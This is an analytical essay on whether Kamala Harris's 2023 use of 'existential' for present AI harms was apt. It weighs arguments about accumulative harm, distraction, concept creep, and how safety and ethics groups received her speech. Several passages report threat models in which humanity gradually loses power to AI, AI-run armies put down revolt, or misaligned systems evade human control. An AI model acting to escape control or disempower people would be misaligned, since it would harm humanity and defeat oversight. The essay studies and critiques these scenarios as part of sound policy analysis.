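A person can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step of such a pathway does not automatically support the rest. Someone who gives each premise an even chance, assuming that the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion a chance of about 6 percent, which is far from proof but far too high to ignore. Kulveit and colleagues quote a much more pessimistic estimate from the AI researcher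 Andrew Critch, who gave a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result.

#### Do the harms interact?

Anyone who claims that harms compound should be able to show it, which is difficult. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an imagined person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and harmless, but over months the chatbot may learn which explanations the person likes and make every other view harder to consider. If the person becomes lonelier, the chatbot may be the cause, or the person may be using it because they are lonely.

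Research on social media gives the idea some support. Li and colleagues cite a finding that people who get approval for expressing moral outrage express more of it later. They also cite a study of teenagers in which social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others and little change for the rest, differences that an average would hide.

In response to the charge that her hypothesis is too complex to test, Kasirzadeh calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. Li and colleagues point out that a harm can exist even if it is hard to measure. Both replies are fair, but neither is evidence that AI harms compound across a whole society. Some individual links are well supported, such as the one between polarization and the spread of misinformation. Li and colleagues treat accumulative harms as a separate type of risk that deserves attention alongside existential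 risk, a more cautious position than Kasirzadeh's.

#### Can people repair the damage in time?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe a society that slides toward disaster with little resistance, through feedback loops that only make matters worse. He argues that people notice what a technology is doing to them and organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike over AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's protections for workers, for example, may absorb shocks that would cause unrest elsewhere.

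Jedlička somewhat overstates how passive societies are in these accounts. Kasirzadeh's diagram of rising risk has a zigzag line to allow for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, though they think AI-run police and armies could suppress it. Jedlička's examples are also better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. He acknowledges that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood's writers did better, but they were protecting one profession.

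Kulveit and colleagues also reply that a repair can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost a job, people depend on the government instead of employers, at a time when the government needs them less than ever. Resistance could itself do damage. Jedlička thinks that AI may lead to violent conflict within and between countries, and a country in internal conflict is poorly equipped to survive a cyberattack. He concedes that societies' past success in correcting their course may reflect survivorship bias, because we reason from the cases that happened to turn out well.

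#### Would recovery fail?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, argues that a slow danger leaves time to respond, which is a reason to work on other risks first. A sudden AI takeover may be too late to stop by the time it is apparent. A gradual loss of influence will become easier to understand as it happens, and people will have powerful AI to help them deal with it. The notes also argue that people who own shares and property will still have an income when wages disappear, and that governments can tax whatever AI earns.

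The critic concludes that the convincing versions of the argument depend on another danger, either misaligned AI that doesn't do what people want or a small group of people ending up with all the power. The critic guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power even though technical alignment has been solved are a tenth as likely as either of those.

Some of the original paper's authors replied in an online discussion that begins with *Also very rough response*. They pointed out that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. A worker who loses all his savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. They also compared future humans to British kings, since officials still collect taxes in the king's name but he has no say in how the money is spent. Another participant objected that the kings' loss of power looked more like a takeover than a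 gradual decline, because Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

The participant is right about the kings, but a few people keeping control is not very reassuring. If nobody could ever remove them, everyone else could still end up in Ord's inescapable dystopia. The assumption that people will respond in time is also doubtful. Even Jedlička, who is skeptical of gradual scenarios, gives fossil fuels as an example of a technology whose dangers became clear only after societies had come to depend on it.

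#### Would the loss be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and people have built new ones. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilization. COVID-19 started in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Her reply explains how a collapse could spread around the world but not why it would last. If anything, the pandemic is evidence against a lasting collapse, since most economies recovered within a few years.

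Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and under very different conditions, so some might adapt even after a global disaster. The survivors would only need to keep or regain enough to make a decent human future possible, without having to rebuild today's banks, parliaments or power grids. Anyone who argues that a collapse would be permanent has to show why survivors could never do this, even over thousands of years, and Kasirzadeh's story ends before that point.

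Kasirzadeh begins with harms that exist now but has trouble showing that the damage would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues explain permanence better. In their account, people whose work nobody needs cannot strike, and people who face an AI-run army cannot revolt, so they have nothing left to bargain with. A country that tried to put people back in charge would fall behind those that did not. However, this explanation requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role, including soldiers and senior officials. It is a prediction about where AI will lead, and present harms play only a small part in it. It could come true even if nobody had ever suffered a wrongful arrest or a deepfake.

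### What this means for Harris's examples

Disinformation has the most plausible pathway to existential catastrophe of Harris's four examples. If people stop believing official warnings, their governments will handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis worse. Research on AI persuasion covers only the early part of this pathway. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report that some scholars go beyond calling disinformation a risk factor and hold that a world in which truth has lost its meaning would itself be an existential catastrophe.

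A single wrongful arrest has no such pathway. Kimberlee Williams's six months in jail were terrible for her but did not affect humanity's chances of survival. Arrests like hers could matter as part of a pattern. In Kasirzadeh's story, constant surveillance and discriminatory profiling make people afraid to speak, so fewer would object when a government abolishes their rights. The roughly fifteen known cases in the United States fall far short of such a pattern.

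Mistaken arrests are also a poor guide to this danger, because a repressive government would benefit most from facial recognition that works. More accurate software might have prevented Williams's arrest, but it would also help such a government find its real opponents. Measures that protect people from false matches can therefore leave the larger risk unchanged or even increase it, unless they also limit when the police may search for a face.

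The older man's loss of his healthcare plan could contribute to general distrust of institutions, but only if the same thing happened to a great many people, and even then much more would have to go wrong before a collapse. The abused woman's case has almost no connection to a collapse, because her partner threatens her in private. If fear of deepfakes drove many women out of politics, democratic institutions would suffer, but that would be a different harm from hers.

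Under the accumulative argument, harms can therefore rank very differently than they do for the people who suffer them. A government that funded protection only against harms that could plausibly lead to collapse would spend heavily on securing power grids and countering disinformation, and almost nothing on protecting the woman or the older man.

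## The arguments for and against extending the word

The accumulative argument gives little support for calling the losses of the older man and the woman in Harris's speech existential, because those losses are unlikely to help bring down a civilization. Harris did not state another reason for using the word, but her remarks, her staff's briefing and the writings of critics such as Buolamwini suggest one. People who want to keep the word's technical sense also have an argument.

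### The case for extending the word

1. Calling a harm "existential" gives it priority.
2. Priority should reflect harm to actual people.
3. The people who set the agenda are rarely the people AI harms, so they tend to overlook those harms.
4. The word should therefore cover those harms too.

*Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, by the philosopher Eve Kitsik (2025), explains how a word could give a problem priority. Kitsik asks why people fight over how broadly to use terms like "racism", "sexual harassment" and "human rights", and argues that such terms direct a community's attention, which includes its money and time as well as its thoughts. They do this partly through emotion, because a frightening word makes a problem more prominent in people's minds. They also work through commitment. A university that has publicly promised to deal with sexual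 harassment has to act on a complaint that uses the term, even if the rector feels nothing on hearing it.

Kitsik does not discuss "existential", and the commitment mechanism fits the word badly. The mechanism works only if an institution has already used the word in a promise, and the governments at Bletchley Park kept "existential" out of their declaration. They had made promises about AI *safety*, and Britain was setting up an institute with that name. Harris's broad definition of AI safety therefore had a better chance of moving staff and money than her four questions did.

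The remaining argument is about emotion, but fear can also make people turn away. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least persuasive. Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

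The researchers are campaigners who take extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so they probably would have preferred a different result. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It also used very few messages, only three per theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average. Still, if the result holds, "existential" may be a poor way to win the public's attention, and the story of a man who loses his healthcare plan may be more effective without the word.

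Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes rather than words. Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of whether the public understands "existential" differently from "extinction" or "catastrophic". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard about extinction or severe disempowerment but did not compare terms. Researchers could easily run such a test by giving random groups the same sentence with a different adjective for each group, then asking how many people would die and whether anyone would be left to rebuild.

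The claim that priority should reflect harm to actual people is ambiguous. If "actual" means "already harmed", the claim gives no weight to preventing future harm, including the next wrongful arrest. If it means people who exist, extinction counts too, even for someone who rejects Parfit's concern for future generations. A one-in-1,000 chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

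Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, turns this thought into a rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price is a philosopher and a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He notes that NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real chance at about one in 100. For AI he suggests the much stricter standard of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, though even a one in ten million chance of extinction would mean 800 expected deaths.

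A critic can reply that such a rule lets anybody demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general, but says the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Because these are guesses and Kimberlee Williams did spend six months in jail, there is good reason to be more confident about her case, but not to ignore the guesses.

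The claim about who sets the agenda is largely true of present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies it to whole regions, and quotes a complaint that wealthy parties in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". But extinction would kill the poor along with the rich, so people who worry about it are not worrying only about people like themselves. And if the trouble is that some people have no say, the obvious remedy is to give them one. Harris asked for that too when she said at Bletchley Park that civil society should help to define risk, but calling an older man's loss existential on his behalf does not give him a say.

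Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion also requires that "existential" keep its force when people apply it to many more things. If the word gets attention because speakers reserve it for the end of the world, extending it could make it draw less attention.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

If talk of extinction distracts from present harms, the case for extending the word is more pressing, because describing those harms in the same terms might win some attention back.

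Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the claim into premises, because they found that critics had made it mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
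- It helps companies steer public debate toward future risks.
- It leads politicians to aim their laws at future AI.

The other premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They note that executives dominate policy in many industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down dangers. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

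These replies work well against the claim that governments have abandoned present harms, but less well against the claim that those harms get less attention than they otherwise would. A legislature can lose months to a bill that the governor then vetoes. Swoboda and colleagues also cite continued funding for AI ethics organizations, but that funding might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction. They concede that there may be "*some* distraction". One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though that doesn't weaken the arguments.

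Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, hold the opposite view. They describe a "visibility gap" between the real consequences of AI and the speculative risks that governments discuss, citing Britain's summit and the G7's Hiroshima process as examples. Most of them work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to the use of natural resources.

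The review shows that researchers had written a great deal about present harms, but the team did not count how much time or space policymakers gave to either kind of risk, so it does not measure the gap. Its newest papers date from October 2023, before the summit met. The claim is plausible for the summit, which had set bias and misinformation aside in advance, but one meeting is a small part of what governments do about AI. Some politicians also resisted the trend. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

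#### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on the distraction claim comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The experiments involved 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

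Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are in the next ten years, and how great the impact would be.

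The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the headlines about existential risk. The P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P-value because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

| Rating | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
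|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | First | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
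| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, for the most part, no less worried about immediate harm. If anything, they slightly raised some worries about immediate harm. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

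The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, the only result that looks like distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests a true effect there between −0.2 and +0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely. But half of the people in the second experiment were British and nobody in the third was, so the effect might still be real in Britain.

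The article's title slightly overstates the evidence. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, was more categorical, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

The experiments can't support that conclusion. Each participant read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers had been seeing such headlines for a year. More importantly, survey respondents can give every harm the highest rating, while foundations and committees have to divide limited money and time. A million dollars spent on preventing extinction can't also be spent on helping people who were wrongly arrested, and a committee hearing on one subject leaves less time for the other.

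A better test would compare grants, committee hearings and the work of regulators' staff before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, although researchers would have to separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT. For now, the claim is doubtful for public opinion and largely untested for budgets and legislatures. The case for extending the word mainly needs the claim to be true of budgets and legislatures. Harris did not have to persuade the public to worry about present harms, because people already worried about them more than about extinction.

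### The case against extending the word

1. "Existential" marks harms that nobody survives to repair.
2. Using it for recoverable or individual harms equivocates, meaning that it slides between two senses of one word.
3. The two kinds of harm need different remedies.
4. A word that covers both cannot rank them or tell them apart.
5. People should therefore keep the word for threats to humanity.

Extinction does differ from other harms because it leaves no survivors. If an insurer's software causes a patient's death, his family can sue, a court can order the company to open its records, and a regulator can change the rules for the next patient. People have made flying and surgery safer by learning from one accident after another, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Swoboda and colleagues make the same point about superintelligence, writing that humanity probably gets only one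 chance to respond correctly.

This is a good reason to have a separate word, but "existential" doesn't quite fit, even in its technical sense. It also covers Ord's inescapable dystopia, where billions of people would survive, though they could not repair it. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, since that is what most people in the AI debate are talking about. In that case "extinction" would be enough by itself, as it was in the statement of May 2023. But people can stretch that word too, and a publisher has already called the loss of web traffic to Google an "extinction-level event".

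An example illustrates the charge of equivocation: governments should put existential threats first, and a wrongful imprisonment is existential for the prisoner, so governments should put wrongful imprisonment first. The argument seems to work only because "existential" changes meaning between the two premises. The first is plausible when it refers to threats to humanity, whereas the second refers to a threat to one man.

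Harris did not argue this way. She asked whether the loss of a healthcare plan was existential "for him", and the relational definition depends largely on those two words. Problems arise when they are omitted, as in the *New York Times* headline about "existential harm" that is "already here". Headlines tend to drop qualifiers, so a politician who uses the extended sense should expect to lose them. The safety camp is not always careful either. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Yoshua Bengio has used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably, and that Buolamwini moves between weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them.

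Different harms often need different remedies. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from a model's training data, which might help people whom AI treats unfairly today but do nothing to prevent extinction. Conversely, a rule against helping terrorists make pathogens would not have kept Williams out of jail.

Brauner and Chan (2023), who had both volunteered to help draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present harms and extinction risk share many of the same causes. One cause, they argue, is that nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend. An American health system used software meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the software measured need by past spending. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against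 them. A far more powerful system that pursued the wrong measure could do far more damage. Another cause is pressure to deploy AI quickly with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles for efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

The shared causes are real, but on Harris's list they fit only the older man and the young father, not the woman, whose partner's software works as intended. In any case, needing different remedies is a weak reason to use different words. Colds and cancer are both called diseases, though doctors treat them differently. Even in its technical sense, "existential risk" covers both engineered pandemics and runaway AI, which need very different precautions.

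That also answers much of the worry that people could not distinguish the two kinds of harm if one word covered both. Kitsik borrows an example from the philosophers Alex Barber and Robert Stainton, who point out that Spanish speakers use *dedos* for both fingers and toes without confusing them. Speakers can always add a few words, as in "existential for the family" or "existential for humanity". Having to add them is less convenient, but that is a smaller problem than confusion would be.

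Ranking harms is harder, though the word may not be the reason. *Reluctance to Downplay*, a series of seven experiments with 6,075 American adults, found that people who start from a milder act readily condemn a worse one more strongly, but people who start from the worse act often condemn the milder one just as strongly. Saying that something is "less bad" can sound like an excuse for it. The experiments were about wrongdoing, not risk. If the pattern carries over, Harris chose the order that makes comparison harder. She began with the end of humanity and then asked about one man's healthcare plan, and few listeners would have wanted to say that it mattered less.

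### What happens when harm words widen

Psychologists have studied how other words for harm came to cover more than they used to. Nick Haslam of the University of Melbourne named the process in *Concept Creep* (2016), where he traced six concepts: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. He found both "horizontal" creep, which takes in new kinds of harm, and "vertical" creep, which takes in milder ones.

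The word "bullying" has expanded in both ways. In the 1970s, psychologists used it for children's repeated, deliberate attacks on a weaker child. According to *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021), it later spread horizontally to adults' behavior at work, shunning and online messages. It also spread vertically to acts that are isolated, unintentional, or harmful to someone of equal or greater power.

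Haslam thinks concept creep has benefits as well as drawbacks. When people began to call serious neglect of a child "abuse", they recognized suffering they had overlooked, and when psychologists accepted gambling as an addiction, new treatments became possible. Haslam and colleagues also report that people with a broader idea of sexism are more likely to think its victims deserve compensation. Supporters of the extended sense of "existential" hope for roughly this benefit. The possible drawbacks include oversensitivity to small harms and a tendency to take grave ones less seriously.

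That last drawback has some experimental support. In *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 1,819 Americans. Participants read severe examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, marginal examples, or a mixture. In every study, people who had read marginal examples considered that type of harm less serious. The researchers also predicted that marginal examples would disproportionately reduce how serious the harm seemed when they appeared alongside severe ones. They did not find this consistently, which matters here because Harris's speech was such a mixture.

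None of this research is about "existential", and there are several reasons to be careful in applying it. Haslam's words began with fairly narrow meanings and widened. "Existential" was already a broad word, and the bishop who used it in the seventeenth century was writing about one person's "existential good". Bostrom narrowed it in 2002, so Harris's usage looks like creep only to someone who starts from his definition.

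Harris's examples are also not marginal cases, unlike a single rude email described as bullying. The older man she described may lose the care that keeps him alive. She mainly extended the word's scope, from all of humanity down to one person, and applied it to less severe harms in only some of her examples. Nobody knows whether hearing about a terrible harm to one man makes people take extinction less seriously. It might make them take it more seriously, if his story helps them imagine what a larger disaster would be like for the people in it.

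Words for harm do not always broaden in meaning. Haslam and colleagues describe an analysis of the official criteria for mental disorders between 1980 and 2013, which found no general loosening, although the criteria for some conditions, including autism, did become broader. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports mixed evidence of vertical creep (the extension of a word to less severe cases) for words such as "trauma", "grief" and "anxiety". To find out what has happened to "existential", researchers would need a large collection of dated writing about AI. They could then measure whether the word has come to appear with a wider range of subjects and alongside less emotional words.

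Calling a usage "creep" isn't neutral either. Niemi and Young (2016), replying to Haslam, wrote that people, "Haslam included", appeal to harm to defend what they believe is just. Kitsik thinks most such quarrels are about which problems deserve attention. She notes that some progressives welcome a broad use of "harassment" but object to a broad use of "censorship", while some conservatives do the reverse. The dispute over "existential" looks similar. People who think present harms get too little attention tend to like the wider sense, and people who worry that extinction gets too little attention tend to dislike it, even when both say they are only defending clear language.

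### Acting on both without one name

A person can want action on both present and future harms without calling the present ones "existential." Brauner and Chan took this position in August 2023, almost three months before Harris spoke. They called the choice between ongoing harms and future risks a "false dichotomy" but kept separate names for them, and they conceded that work on one sometimes differs from work on the other.

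They proposed four measures that would serve both purposes. Governments should have more control over the computing power and data that companies use to build AI. Independent auditors should examine the companies' work, since audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system evading human control. People should oversee critical decisions, and nobody should use AI for purposes as dangerous as autonomous weapons. More money should go into making AI safe and studying its effects on society, and less into making it more capable.

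Requiring human oversight might have helped the patients in the UnitedHealth case, if the reviewers had been free to overrule the software. It would have helped Williams less, because detectives did compare the two faces and agreed with the software's match. Monitoring large amounts of computing power might reveal that a company is training a dangerous new model, but it would not reveal a man making a deepfake at home. The four measures are a reasonable response to harms that begin with powerful companies and careless institutions, but they would do much less to prevent cruelty by private individuals.

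Price reaches a similar conclusion from the study of risk. He objected to a June 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. He asks why people shouldn't care about both, and argues that anyone who governs AI will have to deal with both and with the connections between them. He admits that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason to plan for all the risks together instead of leaving each to its own specialists.

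His own rule sets out when a risk is too large to ignore, but not how much to spend on it, or how to choose between a dollar that would certainly help one person and a dollar that might very slightly reduce the danger to everyone. Brauner and Chan do not answer those questions either, and changing the meaning of "existential" would not answer them.

Supporters of the extended sense may underrate one advantage of keeping separate names, which is that present harms already have names with legal force. A man whom police arrest because of a machine's output can sue for false arrest, and a woman whose partner threatens to publish a deepfake can now point to a federal crime. These are commitments of the kind Kitsik describes, and no court has made a comparable one about harms that are "existential" for a single person. But by November 2023, present harms had not gained much room at a summit on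 AI safety under their older names. Harris could ask for that room by broadening the definition of AI safety, whether or not anyone agreed with her use of "existential."

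## How the safety and ethics camps received the speech

Harris's broad definition of AI safety pleased those who had been asking for one, and some praised it within hours. Hardly any of them repeated her use of "existential". The safety camp seems to have paid the speech little attention until the summer of 2024, when she became a candidate for president and people searched her record for signs of her views. Some readers thought the passage about existential threats endorsed concern about extinction risk, while others thought it dismissed that concern.

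### Two letters sent before the speech

On 30 October 2023, two days before Harris spoke, more than 100 organizations, academics and campaigners sent Rishi Sunak an open letter calling his summit "a missed opportunity". The letter's organizers were Britain's Trades Union Congress, the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have more say over data and AI. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) names Amnesty International, Privacy International and the AI Now Institute among the signatories. The AFL-CIO, whose president had met Harris in July, also signed.

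The signatories objected to the guest list and the agenda. They called the summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to write the rules. As examples of harm, they cited workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants judged by their postcode, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and artists and small firms squeezed out by a few large companies.

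Harris shared much of this complaint, but the signatories put "existential risks" in quotation marks to distance themselves from the idea, while she accepted the term and applied it to more people. The signatories also claimed, as Harris did not, that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is plausible for some measures. For example, a regulator's powers to inspect a biased hiring tool and punish its maker might also be useful against a more dangerous system.

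The letter is good evidence of what organized civil society thought of the summit, since its signatories include union federations that represent tens of millions of workers. It predates Harris's speech, so it isn't evidence of what the signatories thought of the speech.

In the other letter, sent to Harris on 31 October, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, Representative Sara Jacobs of California and 21 other Democrats in Congress asked her to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit (Markey and Jacobs, 2023). They called global security risks an important priority, but wrote that existing harms to workers, consumers and marginalized communities also needed urgent attention. They hoped she would talk about algorithms that affect access to housing, credit, jobs and education.

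A footnote to their request cites *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, an article Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had published in *Science* that July. Nelson had helped write the AI Bill of Rights while acting head of the White House science office. The demand for a wider definition was therefore familiar in Washington before Harris made it in London. The letter probably came too late to affect her speech, which she gave the next day.

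### Praise for the definition, and one use of the word

Jacobs and Markey issued a joint statement on the day of the speech (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London, Congresswoman Jacobs, Senator*, 2023). They praised Harris for "adopting an inclusive definition of AI safety", which was almost exactly what they had asked for the day before, and called it a significant step in the right direction. They did not mention her use of the word "existential". They focused more on legislation, writing that Congress must pass comprehensive laws on privacy, fairness and transparency.

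On 10 November a coalition of 19 advocacy groups sent Harris a letter of thanks. The Tech Oversight Project (2023), which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, led the coalition. Other members included the consumer group Public Citizen, the youth group Encode Justice, the two largest American teachers' unions, and Access Now, which had also signed the letter to Sunak. The groups commended her for "shifting public attention to these immediate harms".

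In its letter, the coalition repeated three of Harris's examples, the older man, the woman and the young father, but left out the question that followed each one and never used the word "existential". It agreed with her fourth example, that AI was already undermining democracy, and added two cases of its own: deepfakes that circulated during an election in Slovakia, and a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader. Neither case shows that a democracy was close to ending, and the coalition itself described the Starmer recording as discredited.

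The Tech Oversight Project went further in the press release that accompanied the letter, praising Harris for putting present harms ahead of "industry-led talking points that obscure the negative experiences people are having". This was a version of the distraction claim, which Harris had carefully avoided making. Her admirers credited her with choosing between the two kinds of risk, but she had asked for attention to both.

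The main exception on the word "existential" is Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which researches the power of technology companies. She was one of the few civil society representatives at Bletchley Park on both days. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she told government leaders and company executives that the fundamental question was how to define safety, and "safety for whom". She then cited Harris as saying the day before that the risks of denied healthcare or false imprisonment "are existential".

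Harris had asked whether losing a healthcare plan was existential "for him", and whether the imprisonment was existential for the man's family. Kak turned both questions into one unqualified statement that left out the people affected. Her audience knew the speech, and the change doesn't weaken her argument. But it shows how quickly the qualifiers disappeared, even when the speaker was a supporter rather than a headline writer.

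The word was also only a small part of Kak's remarks, which were mostly about the concentration of data, computing power and money in a few companies. She called this concentration bad for innovation, national security and democracy. She warned that a voluntary agreement to test models before release would stay fragile until lawmakers made it binding. She also asked what would happen to the systems already on sale, with known effects on work and privacy.

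The Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) do not seem to have published any reaction to the speech. The League signed a joint statement by civil society participants at the summit, which appears in AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*. The participants asked governments to regulate "the full range of risks", including those already affecting the public. They wanted independent tests, legal liability when things go wrong, and an end to companies assessing themselves. They did not mention Harris or use "existential" for present or future harms.

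That statement came from a wider group than the ethics camp. The signatories included Nelson and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the summit session at which frontier AI was called an existential threat to democracy, but also the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks. They admitted that they were "a limited few" and could not represent all the communities that AI affects.

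DAIR did not sign. Alex Hanna, its director of research, had already rejected the term "existential risk", so she may well have liked Harris's examples more than the word "existential". Joy Buolamwini used the phrase "x-risk of being excoded" in Strickland's *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, but did not connect it with Harris there.

### "A gentle rebuke" and the summit's reply

Politico reporters Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt published the most influential account of the speech on the day Harris gave it. They called her appeal to address the "full spectrum" of AI risks a "gentle rebuke" to Sunak's summit, which had attracted controversy for its "laser focus" on existential risks that had not yet materialized. Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off* (2024) reprints their article.

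The word "rebuke" came from the reporters, but White House officials gave them some support for it. While trying to stay diplomatic, the officials said Harris had included the passage on purpose. One told Politico that the whole world should work together on certain issues and that the vice president had been very clear about this. None of the officials quoted criticized the attention to extinction. Her aides also described a separate purpose, which was to get other countries, including Britain, to treat the American approach to AI as a blueprint.

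The article quotes one ordinary listener, Toccara Baker, an American marketing executive living in Britain, who thought that Harris had "brought it down to a level for people to really think about". Her response suggests that the examples were meant to make the subject easier to relate to. One guest at an embassy event can't represent the public, but her remark fits the message tests in which Americans found jobs and children more persuasive subjects than extinction.

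Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, rejected the idea that the meeting was ignoring near-term risks. At Bletchley Park he told reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown". He said companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than the current ones, so the dangers of such models were near-term too.

Clifford was right that much stronger models were close, and his reply answers the criticism that the summit was about the distant future. But it doesn't answer Harris, who distinguished harms that were already happening from threats to humanity. A model still in training had not yet caused the kind of harm she described, such as the loss of a healthcare plan. Clifford stretched the meaning of "near-term" to cover the summit's agenda, much as Harris stretched "existential" to cover hers.

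Sunak praised the speech. When Harris came to Downing Street that evening, he told her it had been "incredibly significant", according to Harris's *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister* (2023). On a Politico podcast he called it "really important" and denied that Washington had upstaged him. A host greeting a guest in front of cameras could hardly have done otherwise, so his praise is weak evidence that he accepted her definition of "existential".

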